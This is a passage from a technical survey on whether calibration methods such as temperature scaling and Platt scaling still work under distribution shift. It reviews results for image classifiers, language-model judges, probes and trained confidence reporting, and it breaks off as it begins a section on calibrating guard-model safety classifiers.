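A team may know how accurate the classifier is on the new data without having enough labels to measure calibration at each score. Afrin and Shihab prove that this gives a minimum for the calibration error. Let $q$ be the calibrated confidence, $r(q)$ the share of predictions at that confidence that are right, $A$ the overall accuracy and $C$ the mean confidence. Then

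$$\mathbb{E}\,|r(q) - q| \;\ge\; |\mathbb{E}[r(q) - q]| = |A - C|.$$

The inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the plain average but not in the average of absolute values. The equality holds because the average of $r(q)$ is the overall accuracy. If accuracy is 70% and mean confidence is 82%, the calibration error is at least 12 points.

One can rewrite the difference on the new data in terms of what has changed:

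$$A_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}) - (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}) + (A_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{old}})$$

The last term is zero if mean confidence matched accuracy on the old data. In that case, the calibration error is at least the size of the change in accuracy minus the size of the change in confidence. For the overconfident model in the earlier table, accuracy fell by 25 points and calibrated confidence by 5, so the error had to be at least 20 points, and it was exactly 20. A fall in accuracy is therefore a warning only if confidence falls by less or doesn't fall at all. If both $A$ and $C$ are known on the new data, it is better to use $|A - C|$ directly. For example, if accuracy falls by 10 points while confidence rises by 5, the bound based on the changes guarantees an error of only 5 points, but $|A - C|$ is 15.

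The accuracy gap between old and new data can't show that calibration is good. Afrin and Shihab construct an example in which half of all predictions have a score of 0.25 and half have a score of 0.75:

| Data | Right at score 0.25 | Right at score 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New data A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New data B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |

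The scores have the same distribution in all three rows, and the accuracy gap is zero for both new datasets, yet the calibrator is perfect on A and very bad on B. Few real shifts reverse the meaning of a score so completely, but smaller changes can cancel out in the same way.

In their experiments with language models that grade answers, the gap was also a weak predictor of the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When the graders scored answers from another language model, the correlation was 0.09.

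### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee a repair

Unlabelled data from the new distribution are usually much easier to get than labels. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can use the unlabelled data to guarantee good calibration unless it makes assumptions about how the labels may have changed.

Suppose all the new inputs are identical and get the same score. In one world, 25% of them are positive, and in another, 75% are. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both worlds, so any method has to output the same probability $q$ in both. The distances from $q$ to 0.25 and 0.75 add up to at least 0.50, so the error is at least 0.25 in at least one world. If the two worlds have 0% and 100% positives instead, the same argument gives an error of at least 0.50. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds.

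An assumption about the shift can rule out some of the possible label probabilities for the new data. Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities as in the old data, so the old labels can be used to estimate them if the old data include similar inputs. Importance weighting relies on this when it refits the calibrator with more weight on old examples that resemble the new ones. But assuming covariate shift isn't always enough. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem hopeless if the density ratio is unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly.

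Bahi tested a method that depends on such an assumption. The method estimates the network's accuracy from unlabelled data and picks the temperature that makes mean confidence equal to that estimate. On one of the five real graphs, the estimate was 81% but the true accuracy was 38%. Calibration error is at least $|A - C|$, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so setting mean confidence to 0.81 made the error at least 0.43. The measured ECE was 0.432, compared with 0.085 for the uncalibrated network.

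## What to expect with image classifiers

Several large studies have run this test on image classifiers. In most of them, a temperature fitted on in-distribution images reduced the calibration error on shifted images but left much of it. Sometimes the temperature had almost no effect, and with some newer networks it made calibration worse. Much of this variation depends on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before calibration.

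### The first large comparison

Ovadia and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison on the scale of theirs when they published it in 2019. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in 10 classes, and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They distorted the test photos in 16 ways at five strengths, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set.

On each version, they compared the uncalibrated network with temperature scaling and with several methods that change the network itself. The two that did best on these photos were ensembles of 10 networks and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each of many runs and averages the predictions. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the shifted versions.

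| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncalibrated | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Uncalibrated | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
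| ImageNet | Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

In this paper, temperature scaling on familiar data lowered every quartile of ECE under shift on both datasets, compared with no calibration. It cut the median by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. The abstract says that post-hoc calibration falls short, but the comparison there is with ensembles and similar methods.

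The relative benefit shrank as the error grew. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 46% at the lower quartile but only 21% at the upper quartile. The quartiles for each method come from separate rankings of the 80 versions, so temperature scaling could still have worsened calibration on a few individual distortions.

Ensembles were clearly better under strong distortion, but they required about ten times as much computation. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under strong distortion than the original, so the ensemble's size alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. Dropout's benefit was less clear. On ImageNet, it had a lower median ECE than temperature scaling, but its median Brier score (0.754) was worse than those of temperature scaling (0.726) and the uncalibrated network (0.733).

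On the advertising data, temperature scaling had the opposite effect. When Ovadia and colleagues randomised features in the Criteo data, the median ECE was 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it. All three quartiles of the ECE, the Brier score and the log loss got worse. This may have happened because the fitted temperature was below 1, which would have raised the network's confidence just before the shift made its predictions less reliable. The harm was small, and it occurred in a network for tabular data.

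### Newer networks

The networks in that comparison were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Newer designs such as the Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the old findings still held for these newer designs. Their measurements cover 180 models from 16 families.

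Each temperature was fitted on 10,000 ImageNet validation photos. The tests used the other 40,000 photos, corrupted copies of them, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes.

Calibration still got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions, than for the other families. This was true before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photos but better calibrated under heavy corruption.

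Minderer and colleagues found that the network families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on clean photos also had the best combination on the natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data doesn't usually carry over, but they were comparing calibration methods rather than networks. Clean results could therefore help in choosing a network even if they are a poor guide for choosing a calibrator.

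Using a ViT does not guarantee good calibration under distribution shift. Su and colleagues trained five types of network from random weights, and ViT had the highest ECE on new subtypes in each of their four larger datasets. The ViTs that did well in 2021 had been pretrained on very large image collections. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found better calibration in classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) than in classifiers trained from scratch.

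The amount of pretraining data may matter less than having a good pretrained network. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, all three versions had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.019 on clean photos.

A small advantage in calibration is also rarely worth a large loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from one family, letting the user set aside doubtful images for a fixed penalty each. The larger network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the smaller one's, though its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The larger network had the lower total penalty as long as the user set aside no more than 70% of the images.

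### Networks that start out underconfident

Before temperature scaling, the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family seemed to become better calibrated as image corruption increased. It was underconfident on clean images, which partly cancelled the overconfidence that corruption usually causes. After Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose with corruption, as in every other family.

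It was also the only family in that comparison trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to, say, 95% instead of 100%. To see whether smoothing was responsible, Minderer and colleagues trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, networks with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how strong the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every corruption strength.

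Smoothing therefore acted much like a fixed, unfitted temperature above 1. It suited one strength of shift but didn't make confidence follow accuracy any better.

Underconfidence has since become common among strong ImageNet models. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). On clean photos, ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was general underconfidence, which could be corrected by adjusting the single temperature parameter.

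As the images became more corrupted, the ECE of the uncalibrated newer networks fell, as it did for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Calibration removed the underconfidence that had kept their ECE from rising. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three more flexible calibrators in the study also did harm at these severities.

The natural shifts gave mixed results:

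| Network | Effect of calibration on ImageNet-V2 | Effect of calibration on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet and ViT | Lower ECE | Lower ECE, by less |
| Swin Transformer | Almost none | Almost none |
| ConvNeXt | Much lower ECE | Higher ECE |
| EVA | Higher ECE | Higher ECE |

EVA's result on ImageNet-V2 is the most worrying in the table, because those photos differ only moderately from ImageNet's. The harm on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret, because the way its photos were selected exaggerates overconfidence, which makes any calibrator that raises confidence look worse.

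Newer networks can still be a good choice when calibration raises their ECE, because even under severe shifts they had a lower ECE after calibration than the older networks did. A team that has to use EVA on badly degraded images might leave it uncalibrated, but switching to a ResNet wouldn't help.

The advantage that the flexible calibrators, splines and isotonic regression, had on clean photos also shrank as corruption increased. For ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling was better than both.

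### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical tasks: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 to 109,309 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks.

Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable calibrators, whereas splines and isotonic regression had been best on ImageNet. Small calibration sets may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the retinal dataset is large. Calibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ImageNet, and less on the other three tasks.

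Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as dark corners and printed characters. The ECE of every network rose along with its error rate, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under corruption on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that the ImageNet pattern comes from how the networks were trained, especially from extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from their design.

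They didn't separate the effects of design, pretraining data and regularisation, which would require training many large networks. But the medical result is reason enough not to assume that a fine-tuned ConvNeXt will be underconfident just because the original was. A team can check this on its own calibration set in a few minutes.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

The images in the corruption tests are visibly worse, whereas images of new subtypes look normal. Su and colleagues studied new subtypes using four sets of images. The training set, the validation set (which they also used for calibration) and the first test set contain different images of the same subtypes. The second test set contains only subtypes absent from the other three sets.

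The next table shows the results, in percentage points, for a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. The second column is mean confidence minus accuracy on familiar subtypes before calibration.

| Dataset | Initial overconfidence | New subtypes: uncalibrated ECE | New: temperature scaling | New: vector scaling | Familiar: temperature scaling | Familiar: vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
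| ImageNet-25 (broad categories) | 2.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Living-17 (living things) | 4.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Nonliving-26 (man-made objects) | 4.1 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| iNaturalist-25 (species) | 10.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Temperature scaling helped on all four datasets, but results on familiar subtypes alone badly overstate how well it worked. On ImageNet-25, the calibrated network was off by 1.4 points on familiar subtypes and by 17.8 on new ones. The fitted temperatures, between 1.2 and 1.7, were a correction in the right direction but too low for the new subtypes, which needed about 2 to 3.

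The improvement closely tracked the network's initial overconfidence. The reduction was 3.9 points on ImageNet-25 (where the network was only slightly overconfident at first), about 8 points on the two middle datasets, and 11 points on iNaturalist-25. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if the calibrator applies its correction for familiar data to the new data.

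Vector scaling did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25 and worse on the other three datasets. Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling may overfit the familiar subtypes. On all four datasets, the calibrator that did better on familiar subtypes also did better on new ones, so if vector scaling did overfit, the problem was already visible on the in-distribution test set. This is encouraging for teams that have to choose a calibrator without shifted data.

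The results for other types of network were similar. Su and colleagues calibrated five types on each of the four datasets. In all 20 cases, temperature scaling reduced the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes, but a difference of between 3.3 and 19.4 points remained.

New subtypes need a higher temperature, but that temperature makes the network underconfident on familiar subtypes, so it would have to be applied only to the new ones. Low confidence does not identify new subtypes well. A confidence threshold that flags 5% of images of familiar subtypes flagged only 12–16% of images of new subtypes on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

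#### Corruption as a stand-in for new subtypes

Su and colleagues chose corruptions that reduced accuracy about as much as new subtypes did, and found that the corruptions lowered confidence much more. They applied the corruptions to their own test images of familiar subtypes, so only image quality changed. The difference appeared on every dataset. On Living-17, for example, confidence fell by 19.0 points under corruption and by 8.9 points on new subtypes.

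With pretraining, confidence tracked falling accuracy about as well on new subtypes as under corruption. On ImageNet-25, the confidence of a network trained from random weights fell 37% as much as its accuracy on new subtypes and 76% as much under corruption. For a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, the figures were 52% on new subtypes and 56% under corruption. The pretrained network's ECE also rose less on new subtypes, by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. Corruption tests may therefore be a better stand-in for new subtypes when the network is pretrained, though this evidence comes from one dataset and one type of network.

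#### Variety in the training data

Averages over all classes hide large differences between them. ImageNet-25 has 117 familiar subtypes of dog, and on new subtypes of dog, accuracy was 96.0% and the ECE was 2.2 points. It has only three familiar subtypes of big cat, and on new ones, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% and the ECE rose from 2.1 to 80.6 points. Across the 25 categories, those with a larger number of familiar subtypes tended to show less overconfidence on new ones (a rank correlation of −0.82).

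Dogs might just be easier than big cats, so Su and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They gave each category the same number of training images but drew them from one to four subtypes.

| Subtypes per category | Accuracy on familiar subtypes | Accuracy on new subtypes | ECE on new subtypes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 32.5 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 32.2 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 |
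| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 25.8 |

With the same number of images, more variety led to better calibration, apparently because the networks lost less accuracy. If the ECE is roughly confidence minus accuracy, as in the main experiments, then confidence fell by a little over 40% as much as accuracy in all four rows. So confidence tracked the loss of accuracy no better in the networks trained with more variety.

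When a team plans its training set, spreading a fixed budget of, say, 10,000 labelled images over more species, products or machine types is likely to improve calibration on new subtypes more than any choice among standard calibrators.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues found that fitting a temperature on clean images had almost no average effect on calibration under moderate cloud. Of their 16 image encoders, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photos, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. The two pretrained groups were nearly equal on clean images, with accuracies of 85% and 84% and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE was 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the ordinary-photo group. With the fitted temperature, these became 0.403 and 0.251.

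One would expect the calibrator to have a small effect, because it had only a few points of miscalibration to correct on clean images, and the cloud then added dozens.

The averages also hide effects in both directions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE under moderate cloud for six of the encoders and raised it for ten:

| Encoder | Clean ECE | ECE under moderate cloud | Change with temperature scaling |
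|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.030 | 0.27 | −0.025 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.048 | 0.26 | +0.003 |
| DOFA | 0.039 | 0.26 | +0.043 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 |

Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had almost the same ECE on clean images, but calibration helped Prithvi and harmed Swin-Tiny by about the same amount. This is probably because Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident. Temperature scaling still helped Swin-Tiny slightly under light cloud, but it became harmful as the cloud thickened, much as it did for EVA. Even so, Swin-Tiny remained the best calibrated of the 16 encoders under moderate cloud.

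The average log loss is more favourable, improving by about 0.2 with temperature scaling under moderate cloud, but almost all of that improvement came from Prithvi.

The ranking of encoders by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. This fits badly with Minderer and colleagues' finding that well-calibrated networks tend to stay well calibrated under shift. One difference is that all 16 encoders had a clean ECE between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so chance must account for some of the clean ordering. The interval around the correlation is also wide because there were only 16 encoders.

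The satellite encoders' internal representations changed less under corruption than those of the encoders pretrained on ordinary photos, and Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the satellite encoders became so overconfident. If the numbers that reach the final classifier hardly change, its confidence can't fall much, even when the picture has lost the information needed to label it. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, made the fewest confident errors of this kind even though its representations also changed little.

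### Predicting the effect from the fitted temperature

These results look more consistent when sorted by the direction and size of the correction the calibrator learned than by dataset or type of network. Most of these shifts made networks more overconfident, which favours calibrators that lower confidence.

| Fitted temperature | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above 1 | Helps | Usually helps, but leaves a large error |
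| Close to 1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Clearly below 1 | Can help if the network is still underconfident | Often harms |

A temperature close to 1 can mean that the network was well calibrated, or that it was overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others. A single temperature can't correct that mix of errors.

None of these studies was designed to test this rule, although the label-smoothing experiment comes close. The rule also gives no threshold between mild and severe. ConvNeXt and EVA were both underconfident on clean photos, but on ImageNet-V2, calibration greatly helped ConvNeXt and harmed EVA. The rule also depends on the shift making the network more overconfident. If the new images are easier than the old ones, the results in the two outer rows could be reversed.

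Writing down a prediction based on the fitted temperature is still useful before testing on the shifted datasets. If the temperature is 1.5 and calibration raises the ECE on blurred images, the increase is more likely to be a bug than a real effect, and preprocessing is a good place to start looking. The same increase would not be surprising with a temperature of 0.7, and the team should then report how severe the blur has to be before calibration raises the ECE.

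## What to expect with language models and safety classifiers

An image classifier's confidence is usually the softmax probability of the class it picks. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers, so a team first has to choose how to measure its confidence. Language models also do many kinds of task, and the same model can be right 96% of the time on one and 4% on another. Both facts make it harder for a calibrator to work on new data. In most tests, a temperature fitted on one task has reduced overconfidence on others but left large errors. Methods that learn more from the original task have sometimes done worse than no calibration.

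### What serves as confidence

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. If the task has a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", these probabilities give class probabilities much like an image classifier's. Labels of several tokens take more work because they can begin the same way, as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" do. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) therefore follows each label token by token to find its probability.

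The simplest confidence score for a free-text answer is the average probability of its tokens, which *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99 gets a confidence of 0.83. This score partly measures how predictable the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can score low.

Another option is to ask the model in a second prompt whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This method is known as P(True). It is also possible to ask for the confidence as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1, but some models don't reliably output one. Afrin and Shihab found no usable number in about 21% of one model's replies, and counted each of these as a confidence of 0.5.

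A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence on seven datasets. Stated confidence worked well for gpt-oss-20b, but for Qwen3-8B it was worse than random numbers on three of the datasets.

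Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so one question can get both right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. Their probes therefore estimate how often the model answers a question correctly, rather than whether one answer is correct. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.70 has a squared error of 0 against this target but an expected Brier score of 0.21 against single answers, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

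A single score $s$ for "this answer is correct", from any source, can be calibrated with the same methods as a two-class problem, using $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ as the logit. The offset in Platt scaling reflects the model's overall accuracy on the task used for fitting, so it may be wrong for another task.

### An early test on text classifiers

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned the pretrained networks BERT and RoBERTa as ordinary classifiers for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. For each task, they trained the networks and fitted a temperature on one dataset, then tested on another from a different source. The table shows RoBERTa's results.

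| Task | Accuracy, old → new dataset | ECE on old dataset, uncalibrated → calibrated | ECE on new dataset, uncalibrated → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 91% → 79% | 1.9 → 0.8 points | 3.6 → 1.5 points |
| Paraphrases | 91% → 87% | 2.3 → 0.9 points | 9.6 → 7.9 points |
| Continuations | 82% → 42% | 1.8 → 0.8 points | 11.9 → 11.2 points |

Temperature scaling more than halved the calibration error on all three old datasets, but among the new ones it did so only for sentence inference. On HellaSwag, the new continuation dataset, it slightly raised BERT's error, from 12.6 to 12.8 points. HellaSwag has a selection problem like ImageNet-A's, because its makers kept wrong continuations that fooled the same kind of model as BERT. The paraphrase result is more worrying, because most of the calibration error remained after temperature scaling even though accuracy fell by only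 4 points.

### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade answers, which are usually called judges. In their main experiment, they fitted calibrators to the scores that eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters gave on one task, then tested the calibrators on another task. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and output a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the answer was.

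The eight tasks included maths, coding, summarising and several kinds of question answering, with 40 answers each. In each task, 24 answers were used to fit or test calibrators, and the other 16 provided labels for comparison when that task was the new one. For each of the eight judges, a calibrator was fitted on each task and tested on the other seven, which gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. In the next table, negative changes are improvements over the judge's raw scores.

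| Calibrator | Change in Brier score (95% interval) | Share of transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, one other task | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other tasks | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% |
| Isotonic regression, one other task | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 33% |
| Platt scaling, one other task | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |
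| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% |

Temperature scaling was clearly safer than Platt scaling. It harmed 13% of transfers (95% interval 2% to 26%), while Platt scaling harmed 34% (18% to 48%). The exact shares are uncertain because the experiment had only eight judges and eight tasks, with 24 test answers per transfer. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the experiment with answers from a different model, the order stayed the same. Temperature scaling harmed 8% of transfers, Platt scaling 24%, and temperature scaling with 16 new labels 5%.

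The raw scores were so poor that these improvements look more impressive than they are. Their mean Brier score was 0.414, while a judge that output 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Temperature scaling from another task brought the mean down to 0.267, still worse than 0.25, and using 16 labels from the new task brought it to 0.243, slightly better. The judges also ranked answers badly, with an AUROC of 0.61, so much of the benefit must have come from pulling extreme scores toward the middle. A constant 0.5 requires no computation and is worth adding as a baseline to any test of this kind.

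Platt scaling has a specific weakness here. In about a fifth of the fits, its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly the same probability to every answer. Suppose 90% of the answers in the old task were correct and the calibrator outputs 0.90 for everything. On a new task where 30% are correct, its Brier score is

$$0.30 \times 0.10^2 + 0.70 \times 0.90^2 = 0.57.$$

Twenty-four examples are also far fewer than Platt scaling normally needs. But with only 16 examples from the new task, Platt scaling improved the scores much more and made them worse much less often, so which task the labels came from mattered more than how many there were.

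#### Stronger judges

Platt scaling stopped helping when the judges were better to begin with:

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Platt scaling, one other task | Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 1–7 billion parameters | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four newer models, 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

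For the four newer models, Platt scaling from another task made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. This is probably because better raw scores leave less to correct, while importing another task's accuracy still adds about as much error. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive but not established, and the last row covers only one judge. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and current models are considerably stronger, so the last row is probably a better guide than the first to a judge in use today.

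### Moving between question sets

Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others. On average, the ECE was 0.089 higher on the other datasets than on the one used for fitting. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the datasets.

This comparison leaves out the uncalibrated model, which had an average ECE of 0.38. When fitting and testing used the same dataset, the average was about 0.06, so after transfer it was probably about 0.15. The old temperature fit the new questions poorly, but it apparently still removed more than half of the error.

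Tan and colleagues' own method estimates the probability that the base model (the model before its training as an assistant) would have given each token. Base models tend to be less overconfident. The method's calibration hardly worsened between datasets, but its average ECE on these four datasets was 0.20 even without a transfer, higher than the estimated 0.15 for the transferred temperature. A small loss from transfer therefore does not show that a method is better on new data.

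#### Probes

Probes can fail much more severely. Yang and colleagues trained a probe on each of their seven datasets and tested it on the other six. The next table shows some results for gpt-oss-20b. The scores are squared errors against the share of correct answers, and the last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of questions.

| Trained on → tested on | Model's accuracy on each | Score after transfer | Score without transfer |
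|---|---|---|---|
| School maths → competition maths (MATH) | 96% → 96% | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| General exams → graduate science exam | 84% → 67% | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Trivia → school maths | 65% → 96% | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| MATH → harder competition maths (AIME) | 96% → 69% | 0.253 | 0.097 |
| Hard factual questions → trivia | 4% → 65% | 0.569 | 0.103 |
| School maths → hard factual questions | 96% → 4% | 0.863 | 0.026 |

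Random numbers would score between 0.24 and 0.32 on these test sets, so the last three probes were worse than random or no better. Outputting 96% for every question would give about the same score as the one in the bottom row. The probe in that row was trained on questions that the model nearly always answers correctly, and its training data had no examples of failure on obscure facts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially in maths, but not reliably between domains. The table suggests that domain only partly explains the results. Transfer failed between trivia and hard factual questions, although both test factual knowledge. The probe trained on trivia worked well on school maths for this model, scoring 0.038, but the same transfer scored 0.241 with Qwen3-8B. When Yang and colleagues trained a probe for gpt-oss-20b on both trivia and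 school maths, it scored 0.071 on the hard factual questions.

### Results that look better

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, using only maths problems with numerical answers. The training rewarded the first number for matching the model's success rate on the problem, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was correct. The table gives the ECE of the second number before and after training.

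| Test set | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, same source as training | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.137 → 0.022 |
| Graduate science exam (GPQA) | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.248 → 0.025 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.298 → 0.111 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.887 → 0.399 |

Calibration improved on every new dataset, and the larger model was almost as well calibrated on the science exam as on maths. On SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time, confidence remained far too high. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three new datasets for both models, so the improvement doesn't come from extra training in solving problems.

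CALIBER changes the model's own weights in training, rather than putting a frozen calibrator on top of a frozen classifier. A model that learns to produce a confidence can use everything in the question and its own reasoning, while temperature scaling can use only the original score.

Dhar and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a separate network, CalibFormer, to correct the model's confidence. They trained it on three language models and ten classification tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. The average ECE fell from 25.7 to 7.2 points for the small model Phi-4-mini, and from 10.2 to 4.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

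But CalibFormer needs labelled examples from the new task. The network uses the language model's confidence and accuracy on each of a few solved examples in the prompt. This breaks the five-step test's rule that nothing from the shifted data may influence the calibrator. A plain temperature fitted to the same examples reached 9.1 points for Phi-4-mini and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, so the new labels alone could provide most of the gain for Phi-4-mini and about half for Qwen3.5-9B.

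*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) also reports success with calibration data from a different source than the test data. Li, Su and colleagues estimated how often a language model's first, second or third choice of next token is right at each level of confidence, then blocked choices that were right less than 10% of the time. They made one set of estimates from general instructions and another from school maths problems, and tested both on school maths, taking a majority vote over 32 answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 46.5% right with the general data and 47.4% with the maths data, compared with 38.6% without blocking.

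Li and colleagues hypothesize that the relation between token probability and correctness is stable across datasets. Their result is only weak evidence for this, because they measured how many problems the model solved, not its calibration error. The method only has to identify which tokens fall below the cut-off, so it could block mostly the same tokens even if its estimates were several points off.

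### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because CalibFormer and the best judge calibrators used some labels from the new task. Among methods that used none, the results seem to depend on how much accuracy changes and how informative the confidence score is.

If a score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, a well-fitted calibrator predicts close to the old task's accuracy for every answer, which is useless when accuracy goes from 96% to 4%. A more informative score can fall as the questions get harder, in which case the old calibrator may still work. This would explain why Platt scaling did badly with weak judges and why the worst probe results occurred where accuracy changed most.

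Afrin and Shihab found that the accuracy gap only weakly predicts a calibrator's effect, which seems to contradict this. But they estimated accuracy on the new task from 16 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. Other things besides accuracy also change between tasks. For example, the same judge may give high scores to fluent summaries and low scores to correct code.

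### Calibration of safety classifiers

Safety classifiers filter harmful requests to a language model or harmful outputs from it. Many of them, often called guard models, are language models fine-tuned to output "safe" or "unsafe". A guard model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the word it outputs.

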